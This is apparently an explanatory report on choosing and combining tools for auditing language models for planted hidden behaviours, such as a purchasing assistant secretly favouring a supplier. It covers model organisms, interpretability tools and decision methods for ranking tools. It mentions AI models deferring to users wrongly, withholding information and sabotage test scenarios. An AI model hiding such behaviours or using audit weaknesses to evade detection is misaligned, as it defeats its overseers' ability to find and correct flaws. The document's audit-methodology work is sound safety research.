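| DPO afterwards, mixed data | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| DPO afterwards, unmixed data | 20.8% | 0.05% |
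| Conversations, mixed data | 16.2% | 0.02% |
| Conversations, unmixed data | 68.7% | 0.02% |

Integrated training ranks last on activation differences and first on raw activations, so both papers' findings can hold for the same five models. But the raw scores are all below 0.1%, and the gaps between them are about as large as their standard errors. An investigator would hardly notice whether 0.08% or 0.02% of the probability fell on words about submarines. The Pando results matter more in practice. On one retrained model, which the team picked as an illustration, the accuracy of investigators using the logit lens rose from 56% to 76%.

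Little conflict remains between the two papers, but neither supports a general correction such as "expect lower scores on real products". Whether scores rise or fall depends on the tool, the behaviour and whether the investigator has a reference model. The developer of the purchasing assistant may have kept a version from before the flawed records entered its training. Comparing the assistant with that version could make the tools much more sensitive, although the differences would also include everything else the assistant learned in the meantime. An outside investigator without that version should ignore results that depended on having a reference model.

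### Behaviours that nobody planted

Another way to test whether results carry over is to use behaviours that nobody planted, though their true causes are hard to know. To address this in the prompt-edit study that found no uplift from three white-box tools, Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, which finds odd behaviours and tests explanations for them.

CHIVE runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 replies to each. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to see what makes the behaviour more or less common. In one case, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The misleading parameter names apparently caused the mistake, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 replies after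 the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

The team turned each experiment into a prediction question about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the behaviour's frequency had changed by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had changed by at most 15. They discarded cases in between. The table shows how well three AI agents separated the "yes" questions from the "no" questions, measured by AUC, on 1,294 questions about Gemma.

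| Agent | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The NLA and SAE made Gemini considerably worse. No tool helped on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. The NLA mainly made Claude more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

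For example, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel, so it filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the agent had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and leaned towards the right answer.

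Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games because narrow training often makes a model represent something that the prompt doesn't mention, such as a secret word. An investigator can then look for concepts that seem out of place. In the randomNum case, the cause was in the prompt, so it wouldn't seem out of place even if a tool picked it up.

The result has limits as evidence about audits. The agents could read activations but not change them, which ruled out steering. Changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agents had to predict. The study also didn't include gradient attribution, which did better than SAEs in Pando on the related question of which inputs affect a decision. The relevant information may also be only in the model's weights, not in the activations that these tools read.

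The behaviours weren't hidden either, since the agent knew which behaviour to consider and someone with access to the model could have tested the edit directly. An investigator is more likely to want a white-box tool for questions that prompting can't settle, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a tool's failure on checkable questions is a bad sign for uncheckable ones. That seems reasonable for claims about what caused a behaviour, but such a failure is much weaker evidence about whether the tool can alert an investigator to a flaw nobody has noticed.

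Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest causes, which the investigator then tests in other ways. To examine this, Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which Anthropic had used NLAs to explain odd behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In the case where Claude answered English prompts in Russian, Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, an investigator should ask a language model for likely causes before crediting an NLA with finding one.

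The Oakmere preference is both unplanted and hidden, so neither model organisms nor CHIVE's visible behaviours fully represent it.

### Choosing test models for an audit

For the purchasing assistant, the developer could prepare test models as follows.

1. Choose several behaviours that differ from each other, such as favouring a supplier, giving worse advice to inexperienced buyers and ignoring delivery times. A single behaviour may happen to suit one tool.

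2. Plant each behaviour in at least four ways: with example conversations, with invented documents, by integrated training and by distillation from a DPO-trained teacher. Three behaviours would then require 12 models. If there is only time for two methods, integrated training and example conversations make a useful contrast.

3. Match how often the versions of each behaviour appear. Szablewski and colleagues used 435 relevant prompts per model. At a true rate of 30%, two equally biased models will differ by up to about 6 percentage points 95% of the time by chance, so there is no point in trying to match them more closely with that many prompts. The behaviour should also be rare on unrelated prompts and hard to discover by simply asking.

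4. Compare each model with the original assistant on general knowledge, chat quality and ordinary purchasing advice. If it has become much worse, retrain it with DPO or move its weights part of the way back:

   W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ is a weight in the original assistant, W₁ is the same weight after training, and q is between 0 and 1. If a weight rose from 0.50 to 0.60, q = 0.8 sets it to 0.58. In *How to train your model organism*, a model with an age bias still showed the bias at the required rate at q = 0.8 but not at 0.6 or lower, so the developer has to measure the behaviour again afterwards. Mixing in general chat data is a less reliable remedy. It made the medical models' reasoning easier to tell from the original's in all six comparisons.

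5. Give the tools the same access that they will have in the audit. If the investigator won't have a reference model, the test shouldn't use one.

6. Include at least one natural behaviour whose cause somebody has confirmed. CHIVE investigations cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1 to $2 each in model usage, so finding visible ones is cheap. An old bug would be even better, if the developer traced it to bad training data and still has the affected version of the assistant. Investigators who have never heard of the bug can then look for a real flaw with a known answer.

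7. Report uplift separately for each training method and for the natural behaviour. An oracle with uplifts of 40, 0, 0 and 0 percentage points across four training methods has the same average as a tool that adds 10 points every time, but its result depends entirely on the real flaw resembling the one kind of model on which it worked.

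## Combining conflicting scores into a choice

An investigator who tests tools on several kinds of model organism gets several scores for each tool, and often no tool is best on all of them. Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for making such choices. Governments use it to compare road routes or environmental policies. The methods rest on different assumptions and can rank different tools first, even with the same scores.

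This section uses an invented example in which a developer has tested three tools, A, B and C, for the purchasing assistant. The discovery score is the percentage of runs in which investigators found a planted flaw. The explanation score is the percentage of runs in which investigators who already knew about a behaviour identified its cause. Tool A scores 80 on discovery and 45 on explanation, B scores 60 on both, and C scores 50 and 30. The example later adds a fourth tool, D, which scores 20 on discovery and 40 on explanation.

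### Minimum requirements and dominated tools

The simplest method is to reject any tool that falls below a minimum on some criterion, however well it does on the others. *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), a manual for British government departments, recommends this when nothing can compensate for a failure. The method suits practical limits. For example, an SAE is useless to an investigator who isn't allowed to read activations.

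Minimum scores are riskier. A minimum of 50 on explanation would leave only B. But if A's score of 45 comes from 40 runs, its standard error is about 8 points, so its true rate could easily be above 50. The UK's Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), warns against setting such limits tighter than necessary.

The investigator can also remove dominated tools. One tool dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, so C can't come first in a weighted sum unless a weight is negative. Before dropping C, the investigator should check whether C has an advantage the criteria leave out, such as needing little compute.

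Dominance also assumes that the investigator will use only one tool. If there is time for two, C might be worth keeping because it catches flaws that A misses. Dodgson and colleagues describe a similar problem with five possible sites for nuclear waste in the United States. After one analysis ranked the sites individually, the analyst Ralph Keeney did another to find the best three to investigate together, since studying two very similar sites would not be worth the money.

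### Weighted sums and rank reversal

A weighted sum gives each tool a single total:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is the tool's score on one criterion, rescaled so that the criteria are comparable, and each w is that criterion's weight. A common way to rescale is to give the worst tool 0 and the best tool 1:

v = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

For B's discovery score, this gives (60 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.33. The table shows the totals when both criteria have a weight of 1.

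| Tool | Discovery | Explanation | Total without D | Total with D | Total on fixed scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 45 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.20 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| D | 20 | 40 | – | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Without D, A beats B by 1.5 to 1.33. Adding D makes B beat A by 1.67 to 1.5, even though D is worse than both on both criteria and the information about A and B hasn't changed. This is called rank reversal, a change in the order of two options when a third is added or removed.

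This happens because D's low discovery score widens the range on that criterion from 30 points to 60, which halves the value of each point. A's 20-point lead on discovery is worth 0.67 without D and 0.33 with it, while B's 15-point lead on explanation is worth 0.5 either way. Removing a tool can also change the result. If the investigator drops C as dominated and then rescales, A and B each get 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other, so they tie.

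Fixed scales prevent this. The investigator chooses the ends of each scale without looking at which tools are being compared. For percentages, 0 and 100 are natural choices. A then beats B by 1.25 to 1.20, and no other tool can affect either total.

Weights need the same care, because what a weight means depends on the ends of its scale. Both British guides recommend swing weighting, in which the investigator compares the value of moving from the bottom to the top of each scale. If all the tools take between two and three hours to run, running time should get a low weight, however much the investigator cares about time in general.

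Swing weighting also shows what went wrong when D was added. Equal weights originally meant that raising discovery from 50 to 80 was worth as much as raising explanation from 30 to 60. Adding D doubled the discovery range, which now runs from 20 to 80. Someone whose preferences hadn't changed, and who valued every discovery point equally, would therefore double the weight on discovery. A would then beat B by 2.5 to 2.33, the same margin as before.

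A weighted sum also assumes preference independence, which means the investigator can judge a tool on one criterion without knowing how it did on the others. Readability and accuracy don't meet this condition, because readable NLA descriptions are valuable if they are true and harmful if they are false. A weighted sum would raise the NLA's score for readability in both cases. Dodgson and colleagues suggest two remedies that would work here. The investigator can combine the two criteria into one, such as the share of claims that a reviewer both understands and confirms, or set a minimum for accuracy.

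### How far the winner depends on the weights

People rarely know their weights precisely, and small changes can alter which option scores highest. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the UK Treasury's guidance, has an example in which option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight on one of the four criteria from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others by 5 points each, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5.

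With two criteria, the investigator can calculate exactly where the winner changes. Let w be the weight on discovery and 1 − w the weight on explanation. Before D joins, A's lead over B is

(1 − 0.33)w − (1 − 0.5)(1 − w) = 1.17w − 0.5

This is positive when w is above 0.43. If the investigator draws w uniformly between 0 and 1, A wins 57% of the draws and B wins 43%.

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) extends this calculation to any number of criteria by drawing many sets of weights at random. Lahdelma and colleagues introduced it in 1998 for cases where weights are uncertain or unknown (*A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, 2026). The main argument for SMAA is that basing a recommendation on one set of weights is partly arbitrary when several sets fit what the decision maker has said (*Multiple criteria decision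 analysis with the SRF-II method to compare hypotheses*, 2020).

Two of the three main results SMAA produces for each tool are the rank acceptability index and the central weight vector. The rank acceptability index is the share of draws in which the tool takes a given place. A's index for first place is 57%. The central weight vector is the average of the weights that put the tool first. For A this is 0.71 on discovery and 0.29 on explanation, and for B it is 0.21 and 0.79. An investigator who can't name exact weights may still recognise which vector is closer to the audit's priorities.

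A tool's confidence factor is the probability that it comes first at its central weights when the scores may contain errors. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) describes how SMAA can draw both scores and weights at random. Suppose every score in the example has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the scales stay fixed. The confidence factor is then about 97% for A and 90% for B. At equal weights, however, A has only a 69% chance of being the better choice, so measuring the tools again might help the investigator more than arguing about weights.

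The 57% is the share of possible weights under which A wins, not the probability that A is the better tool. Drawing weights evenly is a convention for when nothing is known about them, as *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) explains in an analysis that ranks countries. If the developer is sure that discovery matters at least as much as explanation, w is at least 0.5 and A always wins. SMAA also doesn't prevent rank reversal. If the investigator adds D and rescales, A wins only if w is above 0.6, and its share drops from 57% to 40%.

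### The analytic hierarchy process

Some people find it easier to compare criteria two at a time than to set weights directly. Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP) turns such comparisons into weights. A 1 means two criteria are equally important, 3 means one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 overwhelmingly. For example, an investigator might give discovery a 5 against explanation and a 9 against readability, and give explanation a 3 against readability. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals, so explanation gets 1/5 against discovery.

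| | Discovery | Explanation | Readability | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1 | 5 | 9 | 3.56 | 0.75 |
| Explanation | 1/5 | 1 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Readability | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The geometric mean of the first row is the cube root of 1 × 5 × 9. Dividing each mean by the sum of all three gives the weights. Saaty's own method uses the matrix's main eigenvector, which usually gives nearly the same result. The investigator then compares the tools in the same way on each criterion and adds up each tool's weighted scores.

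Dodgson and colleagues list several objections. If discovery is 5 times as important as explanation, and explanation 3 times as important as readability, discovery should be 15 times as important as readability, but the scale stops at 9. The investigator also sets the weights before knowing the ranges of the scores, the mistake swing weighting avoids.

AHP can also reverse ranks when a tool is added. In its standard form, the scores on each criterion add up to 1, so every new tool reduces the others' scores. If the investigator enters the ratios of the measured scores and weights discovery and explanation equally, B beats A by 0.760 to 0.754 without D. Adding D puts A ahead by 0.638 to 0.629. With the same measured scores, adding D had the opposite effect under the weighted sum.

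Adding a duplicate can also reverse the ranking. If the investigator enters B twice, perhaps as two nearly identical SAEs trained with different seeds, A beats both copies by 0.551 to 0.548. Belton and Gear (1983) first reported reversals of this kind in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*. Aires and Ferreira (2018) trace the wider debate to that exchange in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) shows that linking the weights to the rescaling prevents these reversals, much as doubling the weight on discovery did in the earlier example.

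Defenders of AHP reply that a new option sometimes ought to change the ranking, for example when scarcity is part of an option's value. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that rank reversal doesn't invalidate the method but limits the situations it suits. AHP doesn't seem to suit choosing audit tools, because a second copy of B doesn't make B any worse at finding flaws.

### Outranking

In a weighted sum, a very good score can make up for a very bad one. Outranking methods limit this by comparing tools in pairs. The French researcher Bernard Roy developed the first of them, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. Its basic version, ELECTRE I, calculates two numbers to decide whether A outranks B:

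- Concordance is the total weight of the criteria on which A scores at least as well as B.
- Discordance measures the strongest objection. For each criterion on which B is better, the investigator divides B's lead by the largest gap between any two tools on that criterion, and takes the highest result.

A outranks B if concordance reaches one threshold and discordance stays below another. The tools that no other tool outranks form a shortlist.

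With equal weights in the example, concordance is 0.5 in both directions. Discordance is 15/30 = 0.5 for the claim that A outranks B and 20/30 = 0.67 for the claim that B outranks A. If the thresholds are 0.5 for concordance and 0.4 for discordance, neither tool outranks the other, so ELECTRE treats them as incomparable. This reasonably describes two tools with different strengths, but it doesn't tell the investigator which to use. Dodgson and colleagues work through a case with ten options in which two remain on the shortlist however far they tighten the thresholds.

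The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, and ELECTRE I can produce rank reversals. For example, adding D widens the largest gap on discovery to 60 points, so B's discordance falls to 20/60 = 0.33. B now outranks A, leaving only B on the shortlist.

PROMETHEE, a later outranking method, accounts for the size of each lead. The investigator chooses one threshold below which a lead counts as 0 and another above which it counts as 1. Suppose these are 5 and 25 points, and the value rises linearly between them. A's 20-point lead over B on discovery then counts as (20 − 5) / 20 = 0.75, and B's 15-point lead on explanation counts as 0.5. Each tool's final score is the weighted average value of its leads over the other tools minus the weighted average value of their leads over it. With equal weights, A scores 0.44 and B scores 0.25.

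The lower threshold is useful for audits because the investigator can set it to the smallest reliable difference, so that noise doesn't affect the ranking. But the final score still depends on which tools are compared. A and B tie at 0.46 when D is included. Researchers have combined both families of methods with SMAA, as in *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013). This addresses uncertainty about weights, but the scores still depend on the set of tools.

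### Voting over ranks

An investigator who doubts that the scores are comparable can discard them and keep only the order in which each metric ranks the tools. Pairwise majority treats each ranking as a vote, so tool A beats tool B if A ranks higher than B on more metrics than it ranks lower.

This can produce a cycle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found one in published results for three language models on questions about formal logic:

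| Place | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
| 2nd | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
| 3rd | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model the investigator picks, another beats it on two of the three metrics.

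The Borda count avoids cycles by ranking models by their average place. But as with rescaling, adding a model can reverse the order of others. On a world history test, Gordienko and colleagues compared 15 models on accuracy, time and length, and Claude 3 Opus came third. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude fell to fifth, behind two models it had beaten before. They found similar reversals in 44 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

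Votes also discard the size of each lead. In the A and B example, a Borda count gives a tie because a 20-point lead and a 15-point lead each count as one place.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of combining rankings avoids all of these problems. Suppose there are at least three tools and a finite number of metrics, at least two, each of which ranks every tool, possibly with ties. Arrow considered rules that turn every possible combination of such rankings into one complete overall ranking without cycles. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

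- **Weak Pareto:** if every metric ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single metric whose strict preferences always determine the overall order, whatever the other metrics show.

Pairwise majority meets the three conditions but can produce cycles. The Borda count never produces cycles but violates independence. Using only one metric satisfies everything except non-dictatorship.

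The theorem only rules out methods that work for every possible combination of rankings, so a particular set of metrics may not cause trouble. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles disappear under a condition called single-peakedness. Suppose an investigator orders some SAEs from sparsest to densest. The condition holds if each metric's scores peak at one SAE and keep falling with distance from it in either direction. With an odd number of metrics, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, and the winner is the SAE at the median of the metrics' peaks.

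Arrow's theorem also applies only to methods that use ranks alone. It doesn't apply to a weighted sum on fixed scales, which also uses the sizes of the differences between scores. With a positive weight on each of several criteria, the sum gives a complete ranking without cycles. A tool that scores higher on every criterion ranks higher overall, and no single criterion always decides the order. The order of A and B depends only on their own scores, so adding D can't change it.

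However, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even with numerical scores if each metric has its own arbitrary zero and unit and nobody can say how a gain on one compares with a gain on another. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) builds on Arrow's and Sen's work to derive a related result for machine learning. To use a weighted sum, the investigator must judge, for example, that 10 points of discovery are worth 10 points of explanation, and calculating the averages more precisely can't replace that judgement.

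### Evidence from machine-learning benchmarks

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) tested how much these problems affect real rankings of AI models. They treated each task in a benchmark as a voter and examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. For each benchmark, they measured how much the tasks disagree and how much irrelevant changes could alter the overall ranking.

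For the rank-based benchmarks, they took the top 20% of models and searched the other 80% for a group whose addition would change the order most. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by at least half the length of the list. This is close to a worst case, since real additions aren't chosen to cause disruption, but someone who wanted to promote a particular tool could choose the comparison set this way.

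For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of each task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task but leaves their order unchanged in expectation, so it is mathematically the same as lowering the task's weight. The more the tasks disagreed, the larger the share of model pairs that could swap places, with a correlation of 0.96. On one benchmark with very diverse tasks, changing the relative weights by a factor of up to two could reverse 13% of all pairs. Zhang and Hardt describe this as a trade-off between diversity and stability. For someone choosing tools, it means that weights matter most when the criteria disagree.

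Gordienko and colleagues looked for conditions under which voting works. They tested 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics on the same 57 subjects. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. But the result depended heavily on the metrics. The ranking was consistent in practically every case with three accuracy metrics, in 99.94% of cases with two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, and in 81% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics.

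The high figures are less reassuring than they look because the accuracy metrics differ only in details, such as how much extra text they allow around a correct answer. Two of them will usually agree and outvote the efficiency metric, so the ranking is consistent because it is mostly a ranking by accuracy. Investigators most need help when the metrics measure different things, and majority voting fails most often in those cases.

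When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one option still beats every other. If none does, they suggest shortlisting the smallest group whose members each beat every option outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, 40 had a consistent ranking, 21 more had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist smaller than the full set of options.

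### Double counting and invalid metrics

Near-copies of a test distort weighted sums as well as votes. Suppose the developer adds a second explanation test to the original comparison of A, B and C, and every tool scores the same as on the first. With equal weights on all three criteria, B now beats A by 2.33 to 2.0, because explanation counts twice. SMAA has the same problem: when weights are drawn uniformly over three criteria instead of two, the share of draws in which A wins falls from 57% to 33%.

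Averaging SAE benchmark scores can easily give one metric more weight than the investigator intended, because these benchmarks report the same metric at several settings. For example, averaging sparse probing scores from five settings with one steering score gives sparse probing five sixths of the weight.

Two criteria can be correlated without double counting. Dodgson and colleagues give the example of a drug company that scores compounds on commercial value and on unmet medical need. The two usually go together, but if two compounds had the same expected profit, the company might still prefer the one that meets the greater need. An investigator can ask the same question about tools: if two were identical on everything else, would a higher score on the second explanation test be a reason to prefer one? If not, the two explanation tests should share one weight. Averaging their scores is still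 worthwhile because it reduces noise.

An invalid metric is a different problem, and changing its weight can't solve it. Suppose one metric perfectly tracks how useful tools are and another is unrelated to usefulness. If both have the same spread and the investigator gives them weights w and 1 − w, the correlation between the total and true usefulness is

r = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

At w = 0.5, r is 0.71. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the total then ranks the better of two tools higher 75% of the time, whereas the valid metric alone would always do so. Averaging the valid metric with four unrelated ones lowers that figure to 65%, and any nonzero weight on an unrelated metric makes the choice less reliable.

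SCR's correlation with true quality changed sign between settings in Chanin's tests, so an investigator couldn't be confident whether to give it a positive or negative weight on a real model. A metric that consistently ranked tools in the wrong order would still be informative, because the investigator could weight it negatively.

### A recommended order of use

1. **Remove metrics before comparing tools.** Drop any metric that has failed a validity test or has nothing to do with the audit question, and give near-copies a single shared weight. Every later step depends on this, since none of the methods can detect a bad metric from the scores alone.

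2. **Apply minimum requirements.** Start with access, time and compute, which rule tools out without any judgement about weights. Set a minimum score only if a tool below it would be useless whatever its other strengths, and allow for the score's error.

3. **Remove dominated tools.** Count a lead only if it is larger than the noise. Keep a dominated tool if it might find different flaws and the investigator has time for more than one.

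4. **Fix the scales, then set swing weights and add up the totals.** Choosing the ends of the scales first means that a tool arriving late can't change the order of the others. A reviewer can also check a weighted sum by hand and see which judgement produced the result, which is harder with outranking thresholds.

5. **Find the weights at which the winner changes.** With two criteria this takes one line of algebra, and with more the investigator can use SMAA on the same fixed scales. If one tool wins for every plausible set of weights, there is no need to agree on exact ones. If the plausible range includes the point where the winner changes, as it would in the example if the developer thought discovery deserved between 30% and 60% of the weight, keep both A and B on the shortlist.

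6. **Vote only when ranks are all there is.** Three reviewers might rank several tools' reports by usefulness without being able to say how much better one is than another. Pairwise majority suits this case because adding another report can't change the result between two existing ones. If the votes form a cycle, report the shortlist without forcing a ranking.

ELECTRE is a reasonable alternative at the fourth step if a very bad score on one criterion should count heavily against a tool but people can't agree on a minimum acceptable score. AHP's paired questions can help a group that struggles to set weights, but only if the questions compare swings on fixed scales and the investigator uses the tools' measured scores on those scales instead of the scores AHP generates.

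## Choosing a set of tools when their value is uncertain

Weighted scores help an investigator choose one tool, but an audit of the purchasing assistant may have time for several separate investigations. The tools with the highest scores may all find the same flaws, so they aren't necessarily the best set.

### Two runs on two behaviours

In AuditBench, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues compared an agent that could only chat with the target model to one that could also read conversations from Petri, the automated tester. Petri ran 106 starting scenarios three times on each target, and the second agent could read the 50 conversations that a judge rated most concerning or bizarre. For each behaviour, the table shows successes out of 64 runs, 16 on each of the four models with that behaviour.

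| Behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 | 41 |
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 | 37 |

The totals are almost equal, at 77 and 78 of 128 runs. But Petri helped a lot with deference to users and hurt a lot with animal welfare, even though the agent could still chat with the target. Agents that read Petri's summaries tested the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those tests to follow up topics from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Most of Petri's scenarios give the model a chance to commit sabotage, which isn't similar to either behaviour. Giving one agent both tools therefore doesn't combine their strengths. Running two investigations, one without access to Petri's output, is safer.

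Suppose the investigator can afford two runs and succeeds if either finds the behaviour. If the runs are independent and succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For deference, one run of each kind gives 1 − (47/64)(23/64), or 74%. The table shows the results for all three options as percentages, with regrets calculated before rounding.

| Two runs | Deference | Animal welfare | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
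|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat twice | 46 | Almost 100 | 72.8 | 46 | 41 |
| Petri twice | 87 | 82 | 84.6 | 82 | 17 |
| One of each | 74 | 97 | 85.5 | 74 | 13 |

### Three rules for choosing

Using one of each tool gives the best average. Choosing by average suits a developer who audits many models and has some idea which flaws are common, because the average depends on how likely each flaw is. The table treats the two behaviours as equally likely, but one of each has the best average whenever the probability of deference is between about 8% and 53%. Using chat twice is better below that range, and using Petri twice is better above it. However, the lead over Petri twice in the table is under one point, and three of the four success rates have standard errors of about 6 points, so the data don't clearly show which of those two options is better.

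The worst-case rule, also called maximin, is to pick the option whose lowest figure is highest. That is Petri twice, at 82%. A developer might want this rule if it has promised a minimum detection rate for every flaw on a list, or if any miss would be disastrous and nobody can say which flaw is likelier. In a 1951 passage quoted in lecture notes from the research centre cemmap, the statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic". He objected that it can lead people to act as if they were completely ignorant, however much evidence they collect. The rule is also no help if the list includes a flaw that no tool can find, because every option then ties with a worst case of zero.

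Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available for that flaw. If the model defers to users, one of each succeeds 74% of the time and Petri twice succeeds 87% of the time, so one of each has a regret of 13 points. If the flaw concerns animal welfare, one of each has a regret of only 2 points. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is one of each. A flaw that no tool can find doesn't affect the choice, because every option has zero regret for it. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) recommend the rule for elected politicians who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. An outside investigator is in a similar position if a flaw is discovered after the audit and people ask why nobody used the tool that would have caught it.

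Like rescaled weighted sums, minimax regret can produce rank reversals. Suppose a third tool, used twice, finds deference 95% of the time but animal welfare only 40%. Its largest regret is 60 points, so the rule wouldn't pick it. But it raises the best result for deference to 95%, which raises the largest regret for one of each to 21 points. The largest regret for Petri twice stays at 17, so the rule now picks Petri twice. The investigator should therefore leave out options that they wouldn't seriously consider.

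For the purchasing assistant, one of each is the sensible choice unless the developer needs a guaranteed minimum or has reason to expect a flaw like deference. But these two behaviours are extreme examples. Across all 14 behaviours, Petri did slightly worse than chat alone. An investigator who wrote Petri scenarios about purchasing might also get quite different results.

### Why runs may fail together

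The percentages above assume that two runs on the same target are independent. But each count combines four targets, and some may be much harder than others. Suppose 16 of the agent's 17 successes with chat on deference were on one target and the other was on a second. Running chat twice would then succeed every time on the first target, 12% of the time on the second and never on the other two. The average is 28%, well below the 46% in the table.

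Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, analysed the same problem for software bugs. Let θ_A be the probability that method A misses a particular fault, and E the average over faults. If the applications are independent for any given fault, the share of faults that two applications both miss is

- same method twice: E[θ_A²] = E[θ_A]² + Var(θ_A)
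- two different methods: E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unless every fault is equally hard to find, using a method twice does worse than multiplying its average miss rates suggests, because its miss rate has a positive variance across faults. Combining two methods can do better than multiplying suggests, because the covariance of their miss rates is negative when each tends to be good at finding what the other misses. For the two AuditBench behaviours, chat misses 40% on average. Multiplying gives 16% for two chat runs, but the true average is 27%, because nearly all the misses are on deference. For one run of each method, multiplying gives 15.6% and the true average is 14.5%.

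Using each tool once can't do worse than the average of using A twice and using B twice. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, θ_Aθ_B is never more than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². So if using A twice is as good as using B twice, using one of each is at least as good as either. When one tool is much better than the other, though, using the better one twice may still be better than using one of each.

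Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on railway signalling software, in which 27 computer science students checked code and 36 ran tests. Each of two programs contained eight planted faults. In the first program, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one particular fault. The team calculated from the individual results that two checkers would miss 25.3% of that program's faults, two testers 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%. The last figure is lower than the product of the two methods' average miss rates, 21.7%, because the covariance between their miss rates across faults was negative. In the second program the covariance was slightly positive, but one of each still missed the fewest faults (19.9%, against 23.5% for two checkers and 28.2% for two testers).

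This still assumes that runs are independent for a given fault, which may not be true of AI investigators. In every Petri run on an AuditBench target, the agent reads the same 50 conversations, so a second run provides no new evidence from Petri. Claude Haiku 4.5 conducted those conversations and also powered the agent, so it may overlook the same things in both roles.

Switching to another company's model may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of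 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These results suggest that a person might add more to a set of AI investigations than another AI agent would, although forecasting differs from auditing.

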